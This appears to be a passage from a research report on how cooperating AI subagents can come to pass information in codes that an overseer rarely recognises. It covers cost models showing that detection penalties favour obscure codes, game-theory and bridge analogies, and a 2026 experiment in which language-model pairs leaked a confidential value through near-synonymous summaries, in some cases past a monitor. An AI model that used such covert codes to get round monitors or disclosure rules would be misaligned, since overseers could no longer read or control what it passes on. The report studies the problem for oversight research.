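Now suppose that the team loses something whenever the overseer recognizes a signal. The team then chooses its joint policy γ to minimize

C(γ) = T(γ) + λ·D(γ).

T is the expected cost to the task, D is the probability that the overseer detects a signal, and λ is how much a detection costs the team, measured in the same units as T. The argument that this leads to concealment has five premises:

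1. The team does better on the task if the second subagent learns what the first one knows.
2. Several codes could convey it at a similar cost to the task.
3. The overseer is more likely to recognize some of these codes than others.
4. Recognition lowers the team's score.
5. The agents, or the process that trains them, can find the codes that are harder to recognize and select policies by that score.

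If all five conditions hold, and the penalty is too small to make silence the best choice, the team ends up with a code that the overseer is less likely to recognize.

Invented numbers can show how the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the team loses 1 point for a wrong answer in the four-summary game, so it loses 0.75 points on average if it stays silent. With a plain code, the team would lose no points on the task, but the overseer would recognize the code 90 percent of the time. With an obscure code, the team would lose 0.05 points on the task, and the overseer would recognize the code 10 percent of the time.

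| Cost of a detection (λ) | Silence | Plain code | Obscure code | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | Plain code |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | Obscure code |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 0.55 | Obscure code |
| 8 | 0.75 | 7.20 | 0.85 | Silence |

The obscure code is best for any penalty λ between about 0.06 and 7. If only the plain code were available, a penalty of 0.84 would be enough to stop the team from signaling. With the obscure code available, the penalty has to exceed 7, meaning that one detection must count for more than seven wrong answers. A moderate penalty therefore leads the team to switch to the obscure code rather than stop signaling.

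False alarms make signaling harder to deter. If the overseer also flags 5 percent of innocent summaries, the team is sometimes penalized even when it stays silent, so λ has to exceed 14 before the team prefers silence. If the overseer flags innocent summaries as often as it catches the obscure code, no penalty is large enough to deter the team from using the code.

The argument depends on each of its premises. Without the first, the team has nothing to signal. If only one code is possible, or the overseer recognizes all of them equally well, a rising penalty makes the team stop signaling without first switching to a more obscure code. The same happens if the team is penalized for every disclosure, not just those the overseer detects. If detection carries no penalty, the team has no reason to prefer an obscure code to a readable one of the same quality. And if neither training nor deliberation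 can find the obscure code, the team can't use it.

The fourth premise can be met without anyone setting a penalty. Suppose a monitor blocks the summaries in which it recognizes a signal. The second subagent then has to guess, so the team loses 0.75 each time a signal is detected. The average loss is about 0.68 with the plain code, 0.125 with the obscure one, and 0.75 with silence. Blocking therefore favors the obscure code. It can't make silence the better choice, because a team whose signal is blocked does, at worst, about as badly as if it had never tried. Developers who discard the pipelines they catch signaling and keep the rest create a similar pressure, even if no agent has any representation of being watched.

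The five premises don't require the agents to be hostile. The agents minimize a cost function that their designers chose, and the designers may have added its detection term to discourage signaling.

### Teams that play against an observer

Game theorists have long studied teams whose opponents act on whatever they can infer. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) analyzes the basic case, in which several players with the same payoff face one opponent and look for the strategies that guarantee them the highest payoff. The team members choose their moves independently, so they can't coordinate on a shared random plan.

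Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, uses a small game to show how much a shared plan helps a team. Two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins a point if all three match. If each teammate follows a separate coin toss, both show heads a quarter of the time and both show tails a quarter of the time, so the team wins a quarter of a point on average whatever the opponent does. Farina proves that independent play can't guarantee more. If the teammates instead agree beforehand to follow the same coin toss, they always match each other and win half a point on average. But an opponent who learned the result of that toss would turn its penny the other way every time, and the team would never win.

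Teammates benefit from secrecy here even though neither knows anything about the world that the other doesn't. They hide their joint plan because the opponent can act on it. Similarly, an overseer gives a team a reason to hide its plan only if the overseer acts on what it reads.

*Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Gossner and Tomala, 2007) studies teams that play many rounds against an opponent with an imperfect view of their moves. Teammates can use what they saw of each other's play, and the opponent missed, as a shared secret in later rounds. Moves that create such secrets may score less at the time, so the paper calculates the most a team can guarantee when it best balances scoring now against coordinating later. In the penny game, an opponent who sees every past move can limit the team to a quarter of a point per round. If the opponent sees neither moves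 nor results, one round of separate tosses is enough for the team to average half a point per round from then on.

An earlier model assumed that the team could see what the opponent observed. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) drops this assumption and proves that the team can still guarantee the same payoff, as long as it knows how the opponent's observations depend on the team's moves. If this result carries over to monitoring, agents in a long-running pipeline would need to know how a monitor generally works, but not what it had flagged.

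When the team also has private information to share, its incentives conflict, because simple, revealing moves are the easiest for teammates to understand and also the easiest for opponents to exploit. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that signaling helps a cooperative team but can hurt it when an adversary infers private information from the same actions. Carminati (2025), in *Efficient Learning in Team Games*, calls this the coordination-competition dilemma.

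*Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games* (Yu, Mu and Goodman, 2022) provides early machine-learning evidence that agents can learn to signal covertly when they are penalized for being understood by an adversary. A speaker had to tell a listener which object it meant without revealing the answer to the adversary. The agents learned to do this only with extra training time or shared knowledge about the adversary. Training against the adversary also left them with fewer messages, each with more meanings. Because the adversary was part of the task, the result isn't evidence that agents hide their signals when nothing rewards them for it.

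### What bridge players have to disclose

In bridge, partners may signal through their bids and cards, but they may not keep the code secret. According to *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020), the rules require disclosure so that opponents can draw the right inferences and adapt their own system of bids. A bid that informs a partner can therefore also hurt the partnership, because the opponents use the same information when they play the cards.

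An observer who knows the code can still learn less from a signal than a teammate does. Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff (1990), in *Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards*, give the example of the Blackwood convention in bridge, in which a player's bid shows how many aces they hold. Suppose the bid shows two aces, and the partner who asked has the other two. The partner now knows exactly which aces the player holds, while an opponent with no aces still has six possible pairs to consider.

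Fischer and colleagues also explain that disclosure is enough when the receiver has no private information, because an eavesdropper who knows both parties' methods and hears every message can follow the receiver's reasoning to the same conclusion. An overseer who knows the code can therefore read everything the second subagent can, provided the overseer also has whatever else the subagent uses to interpret the summary. In a pipeline, that includes the subagent's context and its record of earlier rounds.

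Bridge authorities prohibit some signals as well as requiring disclosure. The World Bridge Federation's WBF Systems Policy (2023) prohibits undefined signals, so partners must have an agreement about what their cards mean. It also prohibits signals that only the two defenders have the key to read. The declarer, who plays against them, couldn't read these signals even if the method were published.

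The bridge rules also cover codes that nobody designed. Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge recognizes agreements that partners reach "implicitly through mutual experience" as well as those they discuss. A player may depart from the announced system as long as the partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. Repeated departures become part of the partnership's methods, and the pair must disclose them. Players don't have to explain inferences that any experienced player could draw.

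Under this standard, the pair is responsible for any difference between what the partner knows and what the opponents know if that difference comes from the pair's agreements or shared experience, whatever the players intended. This suits software agents well, since it is easier to establish what an agent has seen than what it meant.

### Is an unreadable signal covert, and is it collusion?

This report calls a code covert if the overseer can't read it, even if the agents happened to settle on it without meaning to hide anything. One could reasonably object that *covert* usually suggests someone is hiding something. If two people speak Finnish on a train in Spain, most other passengers won't understand them, but nobody would say they were communicating covertly. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless uses the word for protocols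 that outsiders find hard to interpret.

The broader usage is still worth keeping, because an overseer misses the same information whatever the reason, but it should not count as evidence of concealment. One can distinguish an arbitrary code from a concealing one by asking what the team's best policy would be if the overseer learned the code. The team would keep using a merely arbitrary code, but would switch to another or stop signaling if the code had been the best choice only because the overseer rarely recognized it. When a rule forbids disclosure, the answer depends on whether the overseer acts on what it reads.

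*Collusion* is a stronger word, and it didn't seem to fit the ordering subagents, because they share the company's goal. But a legitimate goal doesn't settle whether signaling is collusion. Farina uses one mathematical model for both colluding poker players and honest bridge partners, who plan before the game and then communicate only through actions that everyone can see. The difference is what each game's rules allow. Bridge partners who cheat also have a legitimate goal, which is to win, yet the 2017 Laws, as quoted in a WBF commentary, call exchanging information by unsanctioned prearranged methods the "gravest possible offense". The English Bridge Union (2024) reports that the law on communication has since been rewritten, with effect from January 2024.

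By the same reasoning, "collusion" is a fair description of subagents passing on forbidden information in a code they use because the overseer tends to miss it. They are hiding a forbidden means, even though they are pursuing the goal they were given. The word describes their conduct, whether or not they have goals of their own. Replacing them with agents that care more about placing the right order would not solve the problem, because those agents would have even more reason to use the file.

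## Can agents learn to signal by trial and error?

The earlier sections compared a team's possible policies without covering how the team would find the best one. Agents have to find a policy by calculation or trial and error, and they may never find a code that would help them.

### How hard is it to compute the best code?

Witsenhausen's problem becomes finite if the state, the noise and both actions are whole numbers. The task is then to decide, given a list of starting states and noise values with their probabilities, whether any pair of policies keeps the expected cost below a certain limit. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (1986) that this task is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve the traveling salesman problem and many others quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these problems, and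 most computer scientists believe that none exists.

In the worst case, even a merely good code is hard to find. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) constructs cases with n starting states and up to n² noise values in which getting within a factor of nearly n² of the lowest cost is NP-hard. Each starting state stands for a point in a network. The noise makes the second controller confuse two linked states unless the first controller shifts them by different amounts, and any confusion adds a very large cost. Finding the lowest-cost shifts is then like coloring the network so that no two linked points share a color, which is a well-known hard problem.

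Bernstein and colleagues proved a stronger result for Dec-POMDPs. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. Their proof uses a grid and a set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may be neighbors. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if their policies describe a valid tiling of the whole grid, and the number of squares grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

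The two agents in this proof act only once, at the same time, so neither can signal to the other. Their problem is hard because they have to coordinate without communicating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise attributes the extra difficulty of decentralized problems to the lack of a common belief about the state. If a channel makes all observations public, the problem is no harder than it would be for a single agent.

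These theorems concern the worst case, so we can infer little from them about any particular team. Olshevsky notes that they have no implications for Witsenhausen's original problem, for which rounding and numerical searches, including some with neural networks, already give good policies. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of team problems that range in difficulty from NEXP to those that can be solved exactly and quickly.

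Small problems are easy to solve whatever their complexity class. In the four-summary game, the first subagent has 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign forms to categories, and the second has 256 ways to assign answers to forms, which makes 65,536 joint policies. A laptop can try them all in less than a second. If the forms are equally good, 24 of these policies earn the full reward. An overseer therefore can't count on computational hardness to keep a team from finding a useful code.

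### The deadlock between sender and receiver

Each learning agent usually adjusts its own policy in whatever direction has earned more reward, rather than searching through all joint policies, so a team can get stuck without a code.

Suppose that in the ordering pipeline the confidential file is equally likely to be reassuring or troubling, and that the team earns 1 for an order of the right size. Opening the summary with staffing reduces the reward by c, and opening with revenue doesn't. Let d be how much more often the first subagent opens with staffing when the file is troubling than when it is reassuring. Let e be how much more often the second places a small order after a staffing opening than after a revenue opening. The probability that the order is right is then

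1/2 + d·e/2.

The improvement over guessing is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. As in the four-summary game, neither subagent gains anything by starting alone, and the first also loses c whenever it opens with staffing. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" issue and describes it for two agents that start by acting at random. The speaker's messages give the listener no information, and because the listener replies at random, the speaker can't affect the reward.

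Engineers can get stuck in the same way if they improve one controller's policy at a time. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) calls the result person-by-person optimal and notes that it is generally not the best joint policy.

A penalty for signaling makes the trap harder to escape. The first subagent gains by opening with staffing for troubling files only if e is greater than c. At c = 0.1, the second must already be over 10 percentage points more likely to place a small order after a staffing opening. Otherwise the first learns to avoid that opening, and the second has no chance to learn what it could mean. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* derives a similar product for two learning agents and concludes that a code may fail to emerge when communicating carries a penalty, even if the code is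 possible and worthwhile.

### Ways out of the deadlock

If c is zero, small random differences are enough to start a code. Suppose d and e both start at 0.02, and each update raises d by a tenth of e and e by a tenth of d. Both then grow by 10 percent per update and reach 1 after about 41 updates. If both start at −0.02, the agents learn the opposite code, in which staffing means the file is reassuring.

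In practice, agents have to estimate these effects from experience. If e is 0.02, opening with staffing when the file is troubling raises the chance of a correct order by only two percentage points. The first subagent would need roughly 5,000 tries with each opening to distinguish that gain from luck, and the second would have to keep its policy fixed in the meantime.

A lucky success can change both agents' behavior at once. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a learning rule in which every option starts with a weight of 1, each reward is added to the weight of the option chosen, and agents choose options in proportion to their weights. Suppose the first subagent happens to open with staffing for a troubling file, and the second responds with a small order. If the reward is 1, the weight of each choice rises to 2. Each agent then has a two-in-three chance of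 making the same choice in the same situation, so d and e both rise from 0 to 1/6.

A signal can also grow out of an accidental leak. The first subagent may reveal the file before it has any reason to signal, for example because recent text about labor troubles is still in its context. Then d is positive from the start, and the second subagent does better by paying attention to the opening. Once e exceeds c, the first does better by making the pattern more consistent.

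Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) prove a related result in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*. A certain class of learning methods converges on average to the fully informative outcome from any starting point if the sender strictly prefers a different signal in each situation, however the receiver responds, and the receiver has a single best response to each signal.

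Shared expectations have a similar effect on the receiver. If both subagents associate staffing news with trouble, the second may respond to the opening in the first round. With e = 0.3 and c = 0.1, for example, coding benefits the first subagent immediately.

Joint training avoids the deadlock by changing both policies together. At c = 0.1, a team that always opens with revenue averages 0.5, while a team with a code averages 0.95. A training process that compares whole joint policies can detect this advantage even though neither agent could discover it alone.

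Designers can also give agents extra rewards for speaking informatively or listening attentively. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested both kinds, counting a run as successful if its final reward beat the best of 50 runs without communication. Runs succeeded 84 percent of the time with the speaking reward and 64 percent with the listening reward. The paper concludes that such rewards help agents find a shared code but don't completely solve the problem.

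The agents in that experiment had a separate channel for messages, which lets a training program treat messages as continuous quantities and calculate how a small change in a message would affect the listener's performance. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) explains that agents that must communicate through ordinary actions need different methods.

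### An imagined coordinator

The deadlock arises because each agent takes the other's policy as given. Nayyar and colleagues avoid this by treating the team's problem as one faced by a single imagined coordinator, who knows only the information that all the agents share. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each private observation the agent might have made. The agent then applies the rule to what it observed.

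In the ordering pipeline, one prescription is "open with staffing if the file is troubling, and with revenue otherwise." The coordinator hasn't seen the file, but it knows the prescription, so a staffing opening raises its belief that the file is troubling from 50 to 100 percent. If the prescription were "always open with revenue," the belief would stay at 50 percent. In general, the coordinator rules out every private observation for which the prescription would have produced a different action, then rescales the remaining probabilities.

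The coordinator can work out beforehand what each prescription would reveal and how much it would harm performance on the task, so it can choose a code in a single decision, without waiting for one agent to start signaling and the other to start listening. The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because all the agents have the information it would use. If they all run the same calculation, they arrive at the same prescriptions and the same public belief.

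Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the method with two controllers who share one binary observation and each have one private binary observation. Each controller chooses between two actions and so has 16 possible policies, which means an exhaustive search has to check 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared observation separately. For each value, there are four rules per controller, or 16 pairs, so the coordinator has to check only 32 pairs in total.

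Sudhakara and colleagues apply the approach to agents who can share what they know but incur a penalty for doing so. The prescription then also covers whether to communicate, so even silence can update the public belief.

Large problems are still hard with this approach, because a prescription has to specify an action for every possible private observation. With 20 actions and 1,000 possible observations, there are 20¹⁰⁰⁰ prescriptions.

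### Learning conventions in Hanabi

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the coordinator to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five piles, one for each color, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each correct play scores a point, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints to tell a teammate which of their cards have a particular color or number. The game ends after three illegal plays.

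The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, uses a neural network to assign probabilities to the actions a player could take for each possible private observation. The players use a random seed, shared before the game, to turn these probabilities into a rule that picks one action for each observation. The team can therefore try new rules while every player still knows which rule applies. After each action, the program samples thousands of possible hands and keeps those for which the rule would have produced that action.

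For example, in the games that Foerster and colleagues examined, the agents had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Suppose nobody has played a card yet, so only a 1 is playable, and your teammate tells you that your second card is red. If you take the hint literally, all you learn about your newest card is that it isn't red. The deck has 40 cards in the other colors and 12 of them are 1s, so if you ignore the cards you can see, the chance that your newest card is playable is still 30 percent. But if your teammate always follows the convention, the public belief rules out every hand whose newest card isn't a 1, and the chance rises to 100 percent.

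An agent that received one of these hints played its newest card next in over 80 percent of cases. The agents also sometimes tried to play an unplayable card to convey information, which used up one of the three mistakes the team could make.

BAD averaged 24.17 points with two players, compared with 23.37 for the best hand-written program, and got a perfect score in 58.6 percent of games. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of the information BAD's agents conveyed came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and counting cards.

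Two simpler learning agents, which didn't use teammates' actions to update an explicit belief, averaged 23.62 and 23.92. This suggests that agents can also learn useful conventions through ordinary trial and error, given enough practice. All three agents trained for 16 to 21 billion learning steps.

### Experimenting without blurring the signal

Learning by trial and error requires some random actions, but they make signals harder to read. Suppose the first subagent has a perfect code but picks its opening at random in a fifth of cases. When it opens with staffing, the probability of trouble is then only 90 percent. If it always picks at random, its opening carries no information about trouble.

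Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, solves this problem during training. The agent still takes random actions, but its teammates also see which action it currently considers best. They can learn to interpret that action while the agent explores others. After training, the agent always takes the action it considers best, so its teammates no longer need the extra information.

Hu and Foerster first tested SAD in a two-step game in which a team can always earn 8 points without signaling, or 10 with a code. A standard learning method averaged about 9.5 points over 100 runs. SAD, which tells the second player the first player's preferred action, raised the average to 9.97.

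They then trained agents for Hanabi with two to five players. The table gives the average score of each method's best agent. A game scores zero if the team makes three mistakes, and BAD averages 23.92 with two players under this rule.

| Players | Best earlier learning agent | Hu and Foerster's agent without the extra information | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.92 | 23.96 | 24.01 |
| 3 | 20.24 | 23.99 | 23.93 |
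| 4 | 21.57 | 23.79 | 23.81 |
| 5 | 16.80 | 21.80 | 23.01 |

The extra information helped most with five players. With three or four, nearly all the improvement over earlier agents came from other changes to the training method. Hand-written programs that use one hint to inform all the other players at once already scored nearly perfectly with three to five players. The learning agents had therefore found useful codes, but not the best ones. Hu and Foerster suggest this may be because SAD doesn't deliberately explore different conventions.

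### Unfamiliar partners

All of these agents earned their scores with partners from their own training run. If two pairs of subagents learn the four-summary game separately, each pair may learn any of the 24 perfect codes. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will use the same code in only 1 of 24 cases. In another 9, their codes disagree about every category, so the receiver is always wrong, which is worse than guessing.

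In Hanabi, an agent that has learned that "red" means "play your newest card" may play an unplayable card when its partner meant the hint literally, and three such mistakes end the game. Scores collapse when researchers pair agents from separate training runs, even if the runs used the same training method. Researchers developed methods such as other-play and off-belief learning partly to prevent this.

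An agent that scores low with an unfamiliar partner may be good at the task but have learned a code that the partner doesn't know. Signaling is still possible when the score is high, because agents that start with the same expectations can learn the same code separately.

### When silence is as stable as a code

Recent theory helps explain why some teams learn to signal and others don't. Sahitaj and colleagues study games with one sender and one receiver, whose interests may differ. They focus on strict equilibria, in which either player would do worse by changing any of its choices while the other player's stayed the same. They prove that if a fully informative equilibrium is strict, two standard families of learning methods will converge to it from any starting point close enough to it. The proof covers a smaller range of starting points if one of the situations the sender must report is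 rare.

Silence can also be a strict equilibrium. Suppose 60 percent of the confidential files are reassuring and c is 0.1. If the first subagent always opens with revenue and the second always places a large order, the team averages 0.6. If only the first starts signaling in code, the average falls to 0.56, and if only the second switches to small orders, it falls to 0.4. The team would average 0.96 with a code, but neither subagent can achieve that by changing its behavior alone.

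Sahitaj and colleagues tested four learning methods, including proximal policy optimization, which developers also use to train language models. In games with both an informative and an uninformative strict equilibrium, all four methods reliably settled on an equilibrium. The same team could therefore learn to signal in one training run and not in another, depending on where it started, so a single run without signaling is weak evidence that the next run will have none.

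## Do teams of language-model agents signal in this way?

The Hanabi agents learned their conventions over billions of steps of a single game, always with partners from the same training run. Language-model agents do more varied work, often alongside agents they have never trained with. Whether they signal depends on how closely their pipelines match the theory's conditions and on what the models do when a signal would be useful.

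### How today's pipelines compare with a team

*SwarmBench* (2026), a study of how well language models act as orchestrators, describes agent swarms, in which an orchestrator creates subagents during a task. It gives each one a role, a model, a set of tools and a local context (the text the subagent starts from). The subagents work in parallel and report back.

A swarm meets two of the conditions for signaling almost by design. A subagent that has read a long document knows things the orchestrator doesn't, because it sends back only a report, and that report is an action that determines what the orchestrator sees. Two subagents working side by side can signal to each other only if the orchestrator passes something on or both can edit the same files. Otherwise, neither sees anything the other produces, and they form a static team.

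Some systems also have an open channel. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a pipeline for long research tasks, has a shared message board that the orchestrator can read and post to. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the agents, sets each subagent's access to the board whenever it assigns a task. Agents have no reason to hide messages in their actions if they are free to post those messages on such a board.

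The theory also assumes that the agents share one objective, but developers don't always train them that way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers train teams of language-model agents. Of the 84 works in the survey, ten give the whole team one reward, four reward agents individually, and fifteen use a weighted mixture. Most of the others are benchmarks and background works with no reward scheme to classify.

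An agent with its own reward can still have a reason to signal if that reward depends on what the next agent does with its output. After training, rewards no longer change the agents' weights. Their objectives come from what they learned in training and from their instructions, and those instructions may give them all the same goal.

In the theory, all the policies are chosen together, and some training methods come close to this. One method in Zhang's survey trains a single model to play two roles, so every update changes how it plays both. Joint training of this kind can break the deadlock between sender and receiver.

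Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, built a team that closely resembles the mathematical model. They treat a planner, a writer, a reviewer, a coder and a tester as agents in a Dec-POMDP, each with private notes and a limited view of the work. The agents are all trained on a joint reward that penalizes redundant turns and overlong messages. Removing that penalty raised the average number of turns in writing tasks from 8.3 to 10.6.

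Such a team has private information, a common goal and an incentive to send fewer open messages, so its agents may have a reason to signal through their work. Nobody knows whether they did. Qiu and colleagues measured speed, quality and the amount of conversation, none of which would reveal a code.

Training of this kind may also assign credit too coarsely to produce a subtle code. Zhang explains that if a long task ends in one shared reward and training spreads the credit evenly over every decision, the contribution of any one decision becomes hard to detect. A choice of opening that helped slightly would get hardly more credit than one that made no difference. Only one work in the collection estimates what an individual message contributed to the result.

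OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the best-known products, can both run several agents in parallel, but according to Zhang, neither company has disclosed whether it trains its agents to coordinate. These products can let agents observe each other's work. In one Anthropic project, sixteen copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on a C compiler, writing about 100,000 lines of code over about 2,000 sessions. Agents that edit the same program can learn from each other's changes, even without exchanging messages.

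### What Kimi trained, and what it froze

Zhang considers Agent Swarm, a feature of Moonshot AI's Kimi models, the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. When the Chinese company announced Kimi K2.5, it reported swarms of up to 100 subagents taking up to 1,500 coordinated steps. The subagents were frozen, so their weights did not change while the orchestrator was trained. Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the system to a football team in which only the coach is trained.

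The orchestrator's reward, as Zhang gives it, is

r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish.

The first term is the result of the task, the second rewards running work in parallel, and the third rewards subagents for finishing what they start. Kimi's developers gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator was learning only from the result.

Freezing the subagents blocks the usual way for two agents to develop a code. In the earlier formula for the chance of a correct order, 1/2 + d·e/2, training can now raise e, the reader's response to the summary's opening, but not d, the opening's dependence on the file. If frozen subagents happen to open with staffing 10 percentage points more often when the file is troubling, an orchestrator that learns to exploit this fully gets 55 percent of its orders right. If their openings don't depend on the file, training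 leaves it at 50 percent.

But the orchestrator also writes the subagents' instructions, so it has an indirect way to raise d. An instruction such as "lead with whatever matters most" might make a frozen subagent's opening depend more on everything it has read, including the file. An orchestrator trained only on results could come to favor such instructions without any representation of a code. The design makes this possible, but Kimi's published descriptions don't show whether it happens.

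These descriptions are of K2.5. Moonshot later reported swarms of up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps with K2.6. Zhang treats this as evidence of the deployed system's size, not of how Moonshot trained it.

### Reasons to doubt that agents would signal

The theorems describe the best policy a team could have, and language models often miss much simpler improvements. But a team can benefit from a code that is far from perfect. In the four-summary game with equally good forms, using just two of the forms raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.5.

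A more serious doubt is that many agents never train together, so they have had no chance to settle on a convention. But copies of one model share the same training, and they may pick the same convention for the same reason that two friends who lose each other in a station both head for the big clock. Agents can also learn within their context. Even if a model's weights are fixed, its output depends on all the text it is given, so an agent with a record of what it tried and how well it worked can change its behavior from one round to the next.

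Finally, the best reason to expect little signaling in most pipelines is that a subagent can simply tell the orchestrator something in plain language. Limiting the length of reports has little effect on this, because an important fact usually takes only a few words. Signaling becomes more likely when a rule forbids disclosure, as in the ordering pipeline. Experiments that look for signaling therefore need a secret that would help the team and a rule against sharing it.

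### An experiment with four faithful summaries

Dineen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026. A sender and a receiver both saw the log of a routine site inspection that had found nothing wrong. The sender also saw a private value of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and chose one of four one-sentence summaries of the log. All four had much the same meaning; two of them were "The inspection ended without further action" and "The review concluded with no additional measures." The receiver saw the chosen summary and picked a number from 0 to 3, and the team scored a point if it matched the private value.

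The instructions told both agents to maximize the team's score while following all the rules, but did not explain how the score worked. They also told the sender that the private value was confidential and must not be disclosed. After each round, both agents learned whether the team had scored, which is one bit of feedback. The receiver never saw the private value, even after a wrong guess, and the sender never saw the guess. Each agent kept a history of its own rounds. The order of the four summaries changed every time, so a summary's position in the list could not serve as a code.

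The agents had to find one of the 24 possible codes from their own experience, because nobody gave them a code or trained them for the task, and their weights and instructions stayed fixed throughout. In earlier work that Dineen and colleagues cite, by contrast, separate learner models rewrote agents' instructions between rounds.

The experiment tested nine pairings of models, each in 15 games of 24 rounds. After each game, the agents played extra rounds that left their histories unchanged, to measure how well they understood each other. In six of the nine pairings, the receiver identified the private value more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, the receiver was right 95 percent of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the other three values, it received about 1.6 of the 2 bits in the private value.

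The result depended on which model played which role. In a separate set of 30 games, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the sender and Sol as the receiver, the receiver was 65 percent accurate. When the two swapped roles, accuracy fell to 25 percent, because Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

In further variants, a monitor screened the sender's messages or another model reworded them, and some pairs still learned to pass on the secret.

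### What the pairs learned from

Dineen and colleagues then removed feedback or memory to see which the code depended on. Each comparison used its own set of games, so the unaltered version's accuracy varies from one comparison to another.

| Sender and receiver | What the agents had | Accuracy after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | Both histories | 94.7% |
| Sol and Sol | No sender history | 38.8% |
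| Sol and Sol | No receiver history | 24.7% |
| Sol and Sol | Feedback in every round | 87.5% |
| Sol and Sol | Feedback in the first eight rounds only | 58.1% |
| Sonnet and Sol | True feedback | 64.7% |
| Sonnet and Sol | No feedback | 25.0% |

To compare continued feedback with feedback in the first eight rounds only, Dineen and colleagues split each game into two continuations after round eight. Both started from the same histories, with an average accuracy of 54 percent. The continuations with further feedback finished about 29 percentage points ahead of those without it, which barely improved. When Sonnet and Sol received false feedback, in the form of scores drawn at random from earlier rounds, they stayed at chance.

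A receiver without its history guessed 0 on 319 of 320 checks. A sender without its history did slightly better than chance because, when the private value was 0, it chose the sentence "The walkthrough was closed with nothing outstanding" on 79 of 80 checks. For the other values, it usually chose the summary whose number in the list matched the value, which gave the receiver no information because the list's order kept changing.

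This habit is an accidental leak, and it could start a code because a receiver with a memory could learn to use it. The timing in other games fits this account. Dineen and colleagues worked out each pair's final code and used it to decode sentences the sender had chosen after only four rounds. This was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the receiver had been at the time, so the sender's choices had begun to carry the secret before the receiver could fully interpret them.

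The sender's history recorded which sentences had earned points for which values. The drop from 95 to 39 percent without that history suggests that the sender had come to choose sentences partly for what the receiver could learn from them, which would make them signals in the full sense. The test isn't conclusive, because clearing the history also removed the sender's record of its own earlier choices, and part of the drop may have come from the sender no longer being able to choose consistently.

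As another check, in games between Sonnet and Sol, Dineen and colleagues replaced the sender's sentence with one it had used for a different private value. When the two sentences differed, the receiver named the value that went with the replacement 74 percent of the time and the true value 8 percent. A receiver given the history of a different game scored 33 percent, a little above chance, so most of the code was specific to the pair.

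The receiver's method could have been very simple. In the Sonnet and Sol games, a short program that answered each sentence with the guess that had scored most often in the past reached 61 percent, close to the receiver's 65. Dineen and colleagues calculated that if the sender used a fixed code from the start, a learner that ruled out wrong guesses for each sentence separately would be right 71 percent of the time after eight rounds and 99 percent after 24. The Sol pairs were at 54 percent after eight rounds, perhaps because their senders were still changing their choices. Forming a small code therefore takes memory and accurate feedback, but not much reasoning.

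### Expectations that copies share

The reply about copies of one model can also be tested. Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of Sol, some as senders and some as receivers, to match four values with four sentences, with no contact between them. They used four sets of sentences, one each about the weather, the time of day, the points of the compass and the outcome of an inspection. They then programmed a sender to follow either the matching the copies favored or a conflicting one, and tested new copies of Sol as receivers before any play.

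| Sentences | Separately asked copies agree | Receiver right, favored matching | Receiver right, conflicting matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Time of day | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Compass | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Inspection | 65% | 25% | 31% |

All the copies ranked the weather sentences from clear skies to a severe thunderstorm. A receiver that had never interacted with the sender could therefore read every message correctly, or misread every one if the sender used the conflicting matching. Eight rounds of feedback were enough to correct the errors.

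The compass and inspection sentences show that agreement in a questionnaire doesn't always carry over to the game. Copies asked separately about the compass agreed completely, but the receiver's accuracy started well below 100%. With the inspection sentences, which came from the main experiment, receivers started near chance under either matching. So most of the code in the main experiment probably came from feedback rather than shared expectations.

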